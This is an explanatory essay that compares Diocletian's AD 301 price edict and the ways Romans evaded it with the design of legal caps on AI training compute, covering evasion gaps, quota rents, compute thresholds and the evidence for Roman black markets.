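# Diocletian's Edict on Maximum Prices and the design of caps on AI compute

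## How price ceilings, quantity caps and AI compute work

In AD 301 the Roman emperor Diocletian issued an edict that set maximum prices for more than a thousand goods and services and made charging more punishable by death. Within about four years the law was no longer in force. Some researchers now propose legal limits on the computing power used for artificial intelligence. The question is whether such a limit would come under the same pressures and what its designer could do about them.

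Diocletian limited prices, while most of the AI proposals limit quantities. The two kinds of law have more in common than their names suggest, as a small example shows.

### One market under two laws

A price ceiling makes it an offence to sell something above a set price. A quantity cap is a legal limit on how much of something people may make, own or use. Take a market for a single good and let Q be the number of units sold. The demand price, which is the most a buyer will pay for the last unit, is 100 − Q, so the tenth unit goes to someone who values it at 90. The supply price, which is the least a seller will accept for the last unit, is 20 + Q, because each extra unit costs a little more to produce than the one before. With no legal limit, people trade until the two prices are equal. This happens when 100 − Q = 20 + Q, so people trade 40 units at a price of 60.

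Now the government sets a price ceiling of 40. Sellers supply only the units that cost them 40 or less, which is 20 units (20 + Q = 40). Buyers want 60 units at that price, so two thirds of their demand is unmet. If the government instead caps the quantity at 20 and leaves the price alone, output is again 20 units, but buyers bid the price up to 80.

Under either law, one more unit is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 40 to supply. This difference of 40 is the evasion gap. A secret sale at any price between 40 and 80 leaves both better off, unless the penalty they expect outweighs their combined gain of 40.

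| | No law | Price ceiling of 40 | Quantity cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Legal price | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Units buyers want at that price | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Worth of one more unit to a buyer | 60 | 80 or more | 80 |
| Cost of supplying one more unit | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Evasion gap | 0 | 40 or more | 40 |

The "or more" under the ceiling is needed because the figure of 80 assumes that the 20 units go to the 20 buyers who value them most. A ceiling doesn't ensure this, since a buyer who values the good at 45 pays the same 40 as one who values it at 95. If the buyer who values it at 95 gets nothing, the gap between that buyer's valuation and the ceiling price is 55. The economist Hugh Rockoff notes in his Econlib article on price controls that black-market prices can exceed even the free-market price, because the buyers are unusually desperate and the sellers want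 payment for the risk.

Limits can also be too loose to matter. A ceiling of 70 or a cap of 50 units would change nothing in this market, so nobody would have a reason to evade either one.

### Who receives the gap

A gap of 40 on each of twenty units comes to 800, which goes to different people under the two laws. Under the ceiling, it goes at first to the buyers who get served, so the seller can choose whom to favour. Rockoff writes that when the United States held down petrol prices in the 1970s, dealers kept some fuel for friends, old customers, the well connected and anyone willing to add a little cash. In the example, a bribe of 30 per unit would move most of the gap back to the seller.

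Everyone else queues. Rockoff gives the example of a driver in 1979, when the ceiling was about $1.00 a gallon, and supposes that the market price would have been $1.20. She saves $2 on ten gallons, but if she waits half an hour and her time is worth $8 an hour, the wait costs her $4 and the petrol really costs her $1.40 a gallon. Marginal Revolution University's *Price Ceilings* explains that people keep joining a queue as long as the money price plus the waiting is less than the good is worth to them. In the worked market, they would keep joining until the wait cost 40 a unit, and waiting would use up the entire 800 without benefiting any seller. Deacon and Sonstelie (1989), in *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting*, estimated an even larger loss under petrol price controls. Buyers respond to queues by purchasing more on each visit, which has its own costs, and these plus the cost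 of waiting came to about 116 percent of what the controls had transferred from suppliers to consumers.

A quantity cap needs no queue, because the price rations the supply. The buyer pays 80, the unit costs 40 to supply, and whoever holds the right to supply it keeps the difference. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Controlling Quantities* calls this difference the quota rent and illustrates it with New York taxis. In the 1930s the city issued 11,787 taxi licences, known as medallions, at $10 each. It had issued no more by 1995, and by 2013 a medallion sold for $1 million or more. A government can also keep the rent for itself. In the "Plan A" scenario of Larsen and colleagues, which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses, states auction tradable permits to build robots and compute, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Each permit is a right to a share of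 the capped quantity, and its holder may sell it. The permit's price makes the size of the evasion gap public. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes a figure on the order of $200,000 per robot permit in 2032, and its author would expect a higher one.

Caps can also produce a scramble if nobody owns a share. Alaska limited the total crab catch after stocks collapsed in 1983 but set no quotas for individual boats, so crews raced each other in icy seas. Macmillan reports an average of 7.3 deaths a year. In 2004 the fleet reached the limit in three days. In 2006 regulators gave each boat a share that it could sell or lease, and by 2010 the catch took 20 days.

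How a law divides the gains also determines who wants it to last. In the example market, sellers as a group make a surplus of 800 with no law, 200 under the price ceiling, and 1,000 under the cap if they receive the permits free. Merchants therefore oppose a price ceiling, while sellers who receive free permits support the cap and fight any loosening. When New York added 900 taxi medallions in 2004, it raised fares by 25 percent to placate the existing owners. But permit holders are unreliable supporters, because each can profit further by selling more than their permits allow while the others comply.

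### What a failed price law can teach

A price-like cap is any legal limit that some buyer and seller would both gain by exceeding. The ceiling of 40 and the cap of 20 both qualify. A limit on AI chips would also qualify if some company wanted more chips than the law allowed and a supplier could make them for less than the company would pay. Diocletian's law is an extreme case, with very wide coverage and the death penalty, so its failure is worth studying closely. The comparison between Roman markets and AI chips rests on shared arithmetic rather than on any historian's finding, and it fails in two places.

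One difference is the purpose of the law. Diocletian wanted goods on sale and cheap, so a fall in sales from 40 units to 20 would have counted as a failure, whereas a compute cap is meant to reduce the quantity. Suppliers who keep goods off the market rather than sell at the legal price can wreck a price ceiling, but suppliers who withhold chips do no harm to a compute cap. Evidence of secret sales under the Edict, or of trade that moved beyond the law's reach, would therefore be much more relevant to compute than evidence that the Edict emptied the markets.

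The likeness also weakens when conditions change. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that if the planner knows everything, every price control has a quantity control that gives the same result. This equivalence fails under uncertainty. As Weitzman restated it in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2018), a fixed price lets the quantity vary and a fixed quantity lets the price vary. He was writing about the prices and taxes that producers face, but the point also applies to ceilings. Suppose money loses half its value, so the demand price in the worked market doubles to 200 − 2Q and the supply price to 40 + 2Q. At the ceiling of 40, sellers now supply nothing, and the gap between the demand and supply prices on the first unit is 160. The cap of 20 units still yields 20 units, with a gap of 80 that has the same purchasing power as the earlier gap of 40.

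Inflation can make a price ceiling unworkable without affecting a quantity cap. Better methods weaken a compute cap in a similar way. They raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, so a fixed amount of compute yields more and more of the capability that worried the legislator.

Weitzman's rule favours controlling quantity over controlling price when the marginal benefit curve is steeper than the marginal cost curve, which means that missing the target by a little does a lot of harm. By that rule, anyone who believes that AI training beyond a certain scale could cause a catastrophe has grounds to limit the amount of compute directly instead of taxing it and waiting to see how much people buy.

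### Ways round a ceiling

The most obvious ways to evade a price ceiling are to sell above it in secret or to hold back goods and wait for the law to lapse. Many other methods keep to the letter of the law, such as charging the legal price but delivering less. Rockoff gives examples from the United States in the Second World War, when butchers put more fat in hamburger, confectioners shrank their chocolate bars and landlords of rent-controlled flats cut back on repairs. The government can respond with product standards, but then it needs inspectors for the standards as well as for the prices.

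In tying, the seller delivers the full good at the legal price and recovers the gap on another product that the buyer must also take. In the First World War, shoppers who wanted wheat flour at the official price often had to buy unwanted rye or potato flour too. In the worked market, a seller could offer one unit at 40 if the buyer also pays 35 for an uncapped trinket worth 5. The buyer then pays 75 for goods worth 85, and no one has broken the ceiling. Barter involves no money price, so when two people swap grain for cloth, an official has nothing to compare with the list, though legislators can write the law to cover exchanges too.

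Trade can also move to another province, buyer or product. In wartime, the American government hoped to control prices in only a few concentrated industries. Rockoff describes how demand shifted from controlled goods to uncontrolled ones, whose prices then rose faster, until the government was controlling prices across the economy. New York required medallions only for taxis hailed on the street, and cars booked in advance came to provide much of the service.

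In all of these methods, people adjust whatever the law does not count. Quality therefore tends to fall under a price ceiling, because sellers put less into each unit, and to rise under a quantity cap, because each legal unit is valuable and its user has a strong reason to get more out of it. Users of compute can do this legally by making their algorithms more efficient.

### What compute is

Compute is the processing that computer chips do to train or run an AI model. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many calculations at the same time. Companies install thousands of them in data centres, large buildings full of servers, networking and cooling equipment. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, distinguishes training from inference. In training, developers expose a model to huge sets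 of text, images or other data until it learns to perform tasks. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions.

Computing work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is rated at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for low-precision calculations, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Chips in real use run well below their rated speed. At half the rated speed, sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) and about twenty years to perform 10^25. A hundred thousand of them would take twelve days to perform 10^26. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International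 AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). OpenAI's compute grew from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A limit on only one of these uses would leave the other uncapped. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes capping inference but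 not training, whereas most safety proposals target training.

The companies that use the most compute often don't own it. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, which sell the use of chips in their data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Ownership affects how easily outsiders can detect evasion. When a developer rents, an illegal purchase of compute involves a buyer and a seller, and either may keep records or talk. Google DeepMind uses chips that belong to its own parent company. The evasion gap is just as real there, but no sale has to take place that an outsider might notice.

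### Caps and thresholds

Many of the numbers in AI law are thresholds rather than caps. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). The provider may still train a model ten times larger. Erben and colleagues recommend compute thresholds mainly for picking out the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny.

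A cap on AI compute forbids training runs above a set limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that combines a cap with a lower threshold for oversight. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

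Duties leave a smaller evasion gap than a cap does. Suppose that, in the worked market, the law sets no limit but imposes duties that add 5 to the cost of each unit. Sales fall only from 40 units to 37.5, and a seller who evades the duties gains 5 a unit, compared with 40 for breaking the cap. Some people will cheat for 5, or keep their projects just below the threshold where the duties apply, but a modest penalty outweighs the gain. A duty to obtain approval is harder to classify. If officials approve nearly every request, people who evade the duty avoid only paperwork and delay. Once officials begin to refuse requests, the rejected applicants face a cap and its full evasion gap.

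## What the Edict ordered and why prices were rising

Diocletian became emperor in 284 and from 293 ruled with three colleagues. He and Maximian held the senior title of Augustus, and Constantius and Galerius held the junior title of Caesar. All four put their names to the Edict. By then, rising prices were an old problem. Egypt is the only part of the empire with enough surviving records to measure inflation, and prices there had risen about tenfold around 274.

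### The coinage

The denarius had once been Rome's ordinary silver coin, but by 301 it was a unit of account. People stated prices in denarii and paid with other coins. From 294 Diocletian's mints issued a new set of coins. The gold aureus came to weigh a sixtieth of a Roman pound, which was about 327 grams, and the silver argenteus a ninety-sixth. The nummus was a large bronze coin of about 10 grams, containing around 4 percent silver.

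In practice, people paid for most things in nummi. *An English translation of the Edict on Maximum Prices* (Kropff, 2016) explains that gold coins served as bullion and that the argenteus is scarce among finds. People probably made large payments in sealed bags of nummi.

On 1 September 301 a new law changed what the coins were worth without changing the coins themselves. The text, which scholars call the Currency Dossier, survives only in fragments on the front of a public building at Aphrodisias in western Turkey. Dickey (2024), in *Diocletian's edict of maximum prices at the Civil Basilica in Aphrodisias*, a review of Michael Crawford's edition of the inscriptions, writes that the law seems to have doubled the value of certain coins in denarii. On the usual reconstruction the nummus rose from 12.5 denarii to 25, and the argenteus from 50 to 100. Scholars infer the older values because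 the coins seldom carry a mark of value.

The Edict's maximum prices for metals show roughly how far the coins' legal values differed from the value of their metal. A pound of refined silver could cost up to 6,000 denarii and a pound of unworked bronze up to 50. A nummus weighed about 1/32 of a pound and was 4 percent silver, so it held silver worth 7.5 denarii (6,000 × 0.04 ÷ 32) and bronze worth about 1.5.

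| Coin | Legal value before 1 September 301 | Legal value after | Value of the metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nummus | 12.5 denarii | 25 denarii | about 9 denarii |
| Argenteus | 50 denarii | 100 denarii | about 58 denarii |

Before September the nummus was valued at about 40 percent more than the metal in it, and the argenteus at slightly less. Afterwards the nummus was valued at nearly three times the worth of its metal.

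Doubling the legal value of a coin raises prices most directly when sellers set prices by the number of coins they receive. Suppose a farmer sold a pig for 40 nummi, or 500 denarii, before the coin's value doubled on 1 September. If he still charges 500 denarii afterwards, he gets 20 nummi, with half the metal. To get 40 nummi, he must charge 1,000 denarii, twice the old price.

The mint added to the pressure on prices. Before September, it could turn about 9 denarii of metal into a nummus that the government spent as 12.5. Afterward, the government could spend the same coin as 25, a profit of about 16 denarii less the cost of striking it. That gave both forgers and a government short of money a reason to strike more. More coins spent on the same goods would raise prices again, so anyone who expected this had reason to spend nummi quickly and save in gold.

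Debasement does not automatically raise prices. Modern banknotes contain almost nothing of value, but they keep their purchasing power as long as the issuer limits the supply and people trust it to keep doing so. Romans had little reason for such trust after the debasements of the third century. In Egypt, prices rose in steps over the next half-century, each after a cut in the coins' metal or an increase in their legal value.

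Once the government had raised the value of its coins, it had its own reason to hold prices down. Official purchases of precious metal first appear in the records in 300, according to Bernier (2025), *Diocletian's Edict of Maximum Prices at the Civil Basilica in Aphrodisias*, another review of Crawford's edition. The purchases were compulsory, and officials that year valued a pound of gold at 60,000 denarii, or 4,800 nummi at the old rate. The Edict's maximum of 72,000 denarii was only 2,880 nummi at the new rate. If the treasury bought at the maximum, it would therefore spend 40 percent fewer coins on each pound than in 300, provided that the price in denarii rose no further.

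### The preamble and the rules

The Edict consists of a long preamble and a price list. Fragments of more than forty copies survive, nearly all from the eastern provinces. Some copies are entirely in Latin, while others have the list in Greek.

The emperors blame high prices entirely on greed and never mention the coinage. "Greed raves and burns and sets no limit on itself," they write in the preamble, in Jacqueline Long's translation, which Kropff reproduces. They accuse traders of watching the weather and counting good rain as a loss, because a full harvest brings prices down.

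The emperors' one concrete complaint is that wherever soldiers march, sellers raise prices beyond four or eight times the proper level, until a single purchase costs a soldier his bonus and his pay. The taxes that the whole world pays for its armies, they say, thus end up with profiteers. The passage is rhetorical and cites no actual price, but the complaint is plausible, since several thousand men arriving in a small town would drive up prices there even with sound money. After 1 September, soldiers also stood to lose from the revaluation. If the treasury kept their pay fixed in denarii, it could give them half as many nummi as before, and they would be worse off if prices in denarii rose.

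In the short rules that follow, the emperors say they are setting maximum prices, not fixed ones. Many provinces enjoy low prices, they explain, and it would be wrong to take that benefit away. Sellers could therefore charge anything up to the maximum. The law would change nothing where goods were already cheap, but would constrain sellers where goods were expensive, such as in big cities and towns on the army's routes.

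The Edict set one list of maximum prices for the emperors' "whole realm". Local harvests and costs differed so much that a single maximum price for wheat from Egypt to the Danube must have been too high to matter in some towns and severe in others. It is less clear how far the law reached in practice. Kropff asks why almost no stone copies have been found in the west, which Maximian ruled, although the chapter on sea freight includes western harbours.

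The emperors also set rules for merchants who bought goods in one province and sold them in another. These merchants were not to sell "more dearly anywhere", so they had to consider the place and the journey when making a deal. The emperors seem to have expected them to buy where goods were cheap and pay for the journey out of the difference between the purchase and sale prices.

The penalty for breaking the statute was death. The same penalty applied to a buyer who colluded with a seller, so the person best placed to report an illegal sale could not do so without confessing to a capital crime. It also applied to anyone who withheld necessary food or services after the law took effect. The emperors thought that withholding goods deserved even harsher punishment than overcharging, because it caused the scarcity.

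The emperors had clearly foreseen two of the simplest ways to evade a price ceiling, selling in secret and withholding goods. But their rule on withholding covered only goods a person already had. It did not oblige a farmer to sow as much wheat the next year or a weaver to stay in business. They also wrote almost nothing about enforcement. They named no inspectors, offered informers no reward, and ended by urging everyone to comply with good will.

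### The price list

The list has about 1,400 entries and covers wages as well as goods, so labourers and grain dealers alike broke the law if they asked for too much. Some of the limits appear below, each also given in days of a farm labourer's pay.

| Item | Maximum in denarii | Days of farm labour |
|---|---|---|
| Farm labourer, one day, with food | 25 | 1 |
| Carpenter or baker, one day, with food | 50 | 2 |
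| Elementary teacher, per pupil per month | 50 | 2 |
| Advocate, for pleading a case | 1,000 | 40 |
| Wheat, one castrensis modius | 100 | 4 |
| Ordinary wine, about half a litre | 8 | 0.3 |
| Pork, one Roman pound | 12 | 0.5 |
| Soldier's boots, without hobnails | 100 | 4 |
| Male slave aged 16 to 40 | 30,000 | 1,200 |
| Gold, one Roman pound | 72,000 | 2,880 |
| Purple-dyed silk, one Roman pound | 150,000 | 6,000 |

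The Edict set separate maximum prices for different grades of the same product. Year-old wine had a maximum of 24 denarii for the best quality and 16 for the second, while ordinary wine had a maximum of 8. Linen came in three grades from each of five sources, followed by three lower grades and three more of coarse cloth for common people and slaves. These grades stop a seller from charging the top price for openly inferior goods. But the list doesn't define "second quality", so a wine merchant could double his legal price by calling ordinary wine "second quality".

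Some goods had no fixed maximum. Buyer and seller could agree on a price for a skilled slave of up to twice that of an unskilled one. They were to base the price of certain dyed and embroidered cloths on weight, materials and workmanship. Land, ships and gemstones do not appear on the list.

Bernier reports that Crawford finds the list rational "even by modern standards". The compilers clearly had practical payments in mind. They priced most fruit and vegetables at 4 denarii, which customers could pay with a small coin, and varied the quantity instead of the price. Four denarii bought five of the best lettuces, ten lesser ones, four eggs or a hundred chestnuts.

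Other figures seem to have been calculated rather than taken from the market. The maximum price of the best linen for a woman's tunic was 11,000, 10,000, 9,000, 8,000 or 7,000 denarii, depending on which of five sources the linen came from. A market is unlikely to produce such even steps, so someone probably ranked the five sources, priced one or two and filled in the rest. That was a sensible way to finish a list of 1,400 entries, but it would have set some ceilings well above the market price and others well below it, and merchants would quickly have noticed the low ones.

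### How far wheat could travel

The Edict's figures show how the rule on transport would have affected the grain trade. Wheat could sell for at most 100 denarii per castrensis modius, and carrying a wagonload of 1,200 Roman pounds could cost at most 20 denarii a mile. The distance at which the transport charge equals the price of the wheat depends on how many modii fit in the wagon.

Scholars disagree about the size of the castrensis modius, because Romans used the word modius for at least five different measures. Kropff, following an earlier editor of the Edict, takes it as double the standard Italic modius, or 17.5 litres. Scheidel (2013), in *Explaining the maritime freight charges in Diocletian's Price Edict*, takes it as one and a half times the Italic modius, or 12.9 litres. The Edict does not give the weight of wheat either, but if a litre weighs 0.75 kilograms, a wagonload of 393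 kilograms is 524 litres. On the larger measure this is 30 modii, worth at most 3,000 denarii. At 20 denarii a mile, carriage costs a third of that maximum after 50 miles and the full 3,000 denarii after 150.

| | Modius of 17.5 litres | Modius of 12.9 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat in a wagonload | 30 modii | 40.6 modii |
| Highest legal price of the load | 3,000 denarii | 4,060 denarii |
| Carriage takes a third of the price after | 50 miles | 68 miles |
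| Carriage takes the whole price after | 150 miles | 203 miles |

A Roman mile is about 1.5 kilometres, so even on the smaller measure, carriage costs as much as the wheat's full price after 300 kilometres. An independent estimate by the historian Richard Duncan-Jones, quoted in Watkins's *Rome*, falls between the two columns. He put the cost of moving wheat 100 Roman miles by land at 55 percent of its value. At that rate, carriage costs a third of the wheat's price after about 61 miles and all of it after about 182.

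The merchant also has to buy the wheat. On the larger measure, carriage costs two thirds of a denarius per modius per mile. If farmers in a district with a good harvest sell at 60 denarii, he has 40 per modius left for carriage and can travel 60 miles before he makes a loss. If they charge 90, he can travel 15 miles. If wheat costs 100 everywhere, he can't legally recover any of the cost of carriage.

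The rule therefore did most damage in a widespread shortage, when a hungry inland town needed grain from far away. Without a ceiling, the town's high prices would have covered the cost of transport. Under the Edict, a merchant could sell there at a loss, break the law, or stay at home. If he stayed at home, he could not legally hold back his wheat and had to sell it locally, which did not help the hungry town.

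These distances are approximate limits. The freight rates were also maximums, so a merchant with a cheaper carter or his own animals could go further. The list's rate of 8 denarii a mile for a 600-pound load is a fifth cheaper per pound, which makes all the distances a quarter longer.

Supplying ports by sea cost much less. Shipping a modius from Alexandria to Rome could cost up to 16 denarii, enough to move it only 24 miles by wagon on the larger measure or about 32 on the smaller. A dealer who bought Egyptian wheat at 80 denarii could still sell it legally in Rome at a small margin.

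The compilers seem to have set the sea rates with some care. Scheidel compared 48 of them with sailing times from a computer model of Roman shipping that accounts for monthly winds. Differences in sailing time explained 77 percent of the variation in the rates, and on average one denarius paid for 1.06 days at sea. He found at least one blunder, a rate of 8 denarii from the province of Asia to Africa, which takes about fourteen days in the model. He also warns that the match with sailing times does not show that the general level of the rates was realistic. The government later sent out a revised chapter on sea freight.

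The fault therefore lay more in the rule that combined the freight rates with the price of wheat than in the rates themselves. The rates were based on a calculation of what it cost to ship a modius across the Mediterranean, but merchants could not legally raise the price at the destination to cover that cost.

### Which came first, the coins or the ceiling?

Historians have usually dated the Edict to between 20 November and 9 December 301, based on Diocletian's titles on a copy from Egypt. Bernier explains that the titles refer to the eighteenth year of Diocletian's reign, which began on 20 November 301, and his eighteenth year of tribunician power, which ended on 9 December. Tribunician power was an authority that emperors formally renewed each year, so the number of renewals indicates the year. On this dating, the Edict came almost three months after the coins doubled in value.

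Crawford puts the Edict first, in the summer of 301, for two reasons. The first is the layout of the building at Aphrodisias, where the price list runs across the façade and the Currency Dossier sits at the top of the pier that frames the façade on the left. He argues that the engravers would hardly have chosen such an awkward place for the Dossier unless the price list had already filled almost all the other space. The second is that he thinks the list is too long and too well organised for officials to have produced it in a few weeks in response to a sudden jump in prices.

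In a more recent review, *Diocletian's Edict of Maximum Prices at the Civil Basilica in Aphrodisias*, Kantor (2026) finds the argument from the layout convincing and adds his own. At Aphrodisias the engraver got the tribunician year wrong, carving VX instead of XVIII. If copyists of the emperors' titles made mistakes like this, a single numeral on the Egyptian copy is weak evidence for a date in November or December. The layout seems the better evidence, though it shows only the order in which the engravers worked in one city. The length of the list is weaker evidence, because officials could have started on it long before they published it.

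If the traditional date is right, the government caused a jump in prices by revaluing the coins and then tried to suppress it by law. If Crawford's date is right, the Edict came weeks or months before the revaluation, and the emperors were responding to an older problem. This fits their remarks in the preamble about having kept silent for many years. Strobel (2016) argues in *Die Aufwertung des Jahres 301 n. Chr.* that the government set the maxima to prepare for the doubling of the coins' value. If sellers could not raise their prices in denarii, every nummus in the treasury would buy more after 1 September than before, at the sellers' expense.

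If the Edict came before the revaluation, its effect also depends on which coin values its compilers had in mind. The maximum price of a modius of wheat, 100 denarii, was eight nummi at the old value and four from 1 September. If the compilers had set 100 denarii as a fair price in the old money, the revaluation halved the ceiling in coins while the listed figure stayed the same. This is the case from the previous section in which money loses half its value and sellers supply nothing at the old ceiling. But if the compilers had used the new values, the ceiling would have been loose in the summer and would have begun to bind only in September, as the government intended.

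According to Kantor, Crawford concludes that the Edict's prices fit a coinage with units of 25 and 2 denarii. The new value of the nummus was 25 denarii, so if it really stood at 12.5 until September, this suggests that the compilers knew about the increase in advance. Crawford believes, however, that they did not know of a plan to raise a smaller coin from 2 denarii to 4. Bernier doubts this, because the prices seem to him to be based on values of 2, 4 and 25 denarii.

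If Bernier is right, Diocletian's officials had allowed for the revaluation, so it cannot by itself explain why the law lapsed so soon. The officials still had no protection against the next change in the coinage, because they set the ceiling in a unit whose value depended on coins the government could revalue or debase whenever it ran short of money.

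## What became of the Edict, and how much of the evasion is proved

Nearly every account of how the Edict failed goes back to two sentences in a Christian polemic, Lactantius's *On the manner in which the persecutors died*. Lactantius writes that Diocletian made everything expensive by his extortions and then tried to limit prices by law. "Then much blood was shed for the veriest trifles," he continues. By his account, people were afraid to offer anything for sale, and the scarcity grew worse than ever until the law, which had destroyed a great many people, was repealed out of necessity.

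### A hostile witness

Lactantius taught rhetoric at Nicomedia, Diocletian's main residence in what is now north-western Turkey, so he was well placed to see the law at work. He also hated Diocletian, who began the last great persecution of Christians in 303, and he wrote his book to show how God had punished the emperors responsible. In the chapter on the price law he calls Diocletian an "author of ill, and deviser of misery". He claims that taxes turned farmland back into woods, that the emperor pulled down finished buildings to try another plan, and that a well-kept field was enough to get its owner falsely charged and executed. He also says that people on the public payroll outnumbered taxpayers, which no empire of peasant farmers could have supported.

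Kropff asks whether anyone can trust a writer like Lactantius on the outcome of the Edict. His claim that "multitudes" died deserves little trust. But he wrote within about fifteen years of the Edict, and many of his readers had bought and sold under it, so they would have had reason to doubt him if he had invented the shortages. It seems reasonable to accept that goods disappeared from sale in at least one large city, and to leave the death toll open.

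Lactantius doesn't say who shed the blood. He may mean that officials executed traders, as the law provided, or that hungry crowds attacked them. Executions would show that the government enforced the law, at least in some places, while riots would show only that people were angry about prices or shortages.

He does not date the repeal either. The usual estimate that the Edict lasted about four years is based on Diocletian's abdication in 305, by which time the law seems to have been out of force. No text of a repeal survives, so officials may have just stopped applying the law. Sitek (2026), in *Emergency Price Regulation as a Constitutional Problem*, points out that neither of the great later collections of Roman law includes the Edict, and takes this as a sign that it was an exceptional measure. Its absence from the Theodosian Code is weak evidence for this, because the compilers collected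 laws only from Constantine onwards.

### Empty stalls and secret sales

Modern writers often add a black market to the story. Kent's *The Edict of Diocletian Fixing Maximum Prices* (1920), which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length, describes traders who ignored the limits, mobs who wrecked their shops and killed them, and other traders who hoarded their stock to wait out the restrictions. Kent concludes that the remaining trade took place at illegal prices and therefore in secret.

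Lactantius mentions no mobs, wrecked shops or secret sales. Kent presents all this as what Lactantius meant "in other words", but most of it is inference. Sitek goes further and credits Lactantius with reporting the growth of informal exchange. Sitek also says merchants withheld goods because the legal price did not cover their costs, whereas the only motive Lactantius gives is fear.

Lactantius's word *caritas* gives the inference some support. The standard English version translates it as "scarcity" and Kent as "the rise in prices", but it usually means dearness when the subject is goods. If prices rose further after the law took effect, some people were probably selling above the maximum, although prices could also have risen on goods that had been selling below their ceilings. Even on this reading, Lactantius describes withheld goods directly and only implies illegal sales.

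Economic theory also gives a reason to expect secret sales. A binding ceiling opens an evasion gap, and some people will try to profit from it. But a historian who relies on this theory where the sources are silent can't then offer the Edict as proof that price ceilings cause black markets, because the argument would be circular.

Egyptian papyri are the documents most likely to settle the matter, but few people would have recorded a sale punishable by death. The closest evidence comes from a generation later, in 327, when an egg-seller in the Egyptian town of Oxyrhynchus swore to sell his eggs in the public market every day and never "secretly or in my house". Fikhman (1991), in *State and Prices in Byzantine Egypt*, explains that officials could check prices only where people sold in the open. The oath shows that officials worried about hidden sales and that some sellers had probably made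 them. However, it belongs to a later system of price control, and the seller did not face the death penalty under Diocletian's Edict.

The Edict is therefore less useful to someone designing a compute cap than its reputation suggests. Its best-attested effect is that sellers withheld goods, which would not weaken such a cap. Secret trade would weaken it, and probably took place under the Edict, but nobody can say how much. Sitek concedes this too, and thinks uneven enforcement and a gradual loss of respect for the law are more plausible than a collapse of commerce.

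### The pigment that met its price limit

Better evidence of Roman evasion comes from a price ceiling on a single good, more than two centuries earlier. Rome got all its minium, a bright red pigment, from one state-owned mine in southern Spain. A company of contractors ran the business under a contract with the state that capped the price at 70 sesterces (a common Roman coin) a pound. Pliny the Elder, who wrote an encyclopedia of natural history in the first century, records that the company evaded the limit by adulterating the pigment.

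If the company mixed one part of cheap red earth into four parts of minium, a buyer who paid 70 sesterces for a pound got only four fifths of a pound of minium. The effective price was then 87.5 sesterces a pound, but an inspector who checked only prices and weights would have found nothing wrong.

The pigment market was about as easy to control as a market could be, with one product, one source and one seller, whose contract the state could have refused to renew. Diocletian's Edict had about 1,400 entries and applied to a vast number of sellers. If a single contractor could dilute pigment under state supervision, millers and wine merchants could surely adulterate their goods under the Edict, but no surviving text describes them doing so. The pigment case is closer to the problem of a compute cap than the empty stalls are, because the company nominally obeyed the limit but changed what each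 unit contained.

### Where the law reached

The Edict survives in more copies than any other Roman inscription. Crawford, the editor of the Aphrodisias text, counts up to 42. He attributes them to a fairly small number of governors, in mainland Greece, Crete, Cyrenaica (in modern Libya), Egypt, and the joint province of Caria and Phrygia in western Turkey. One fragment was found in central Italy, but Crawford thinks someone carried it there from Greece.

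One of these governors, Fulvius Asticus of Caria and Phrygia, added a short Greek edict of his own to the Latin text on the walls of the food market at Aezani. In it he told the local people that the emperors had provided fair prices so that nobody would lack necessities because of other people's greed, and that they meant the measure to last for ever. Blanco Pérez (2025), in *Fulvius Asticus on the Tetrarchic Price Edict*, notes that Caria and Phrygia is the only province in Anatolia where anyone has found copies of the price edict. He concludes that whether the text was carved in stone depended heavily on individual governors, who used it to display their loyalty.

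Stone copies are therefore a poor guide to enforcement. A zealous governor could put up an inscription and do little else, while another could enforce the law from a text on papyrus or painted boards that has since rotted away. Nicomedia has no stone copy because it lies outside the province of Caria and Phrygia, but if Lactantius was describing what he saw there, the law had severe effects in the city. At Stratonicea, in Caria, the masons stopped before the end of the text, so a shopper could not have looked up most of the maximum prices on the wall, even if officials were enforcing them in the market.

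There are other signs that the Edict was neglected in the west. People in Rome may have known of it in 302, but Maximian seems to have enforced it seriously only in his African provinces. Constantius, who ruled Gaul and Britain, apparently made little effort to apply it. Uneven enforcement gives merchants a reason to send goods where they can charge freely, if the higher price covers transport. Such trade would have worsened shortages in the provinces that obeyed. No source records merchants moving goods for this reason, and transport costs would have kept most grain from travelling far by land.

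### The state's own cargoes

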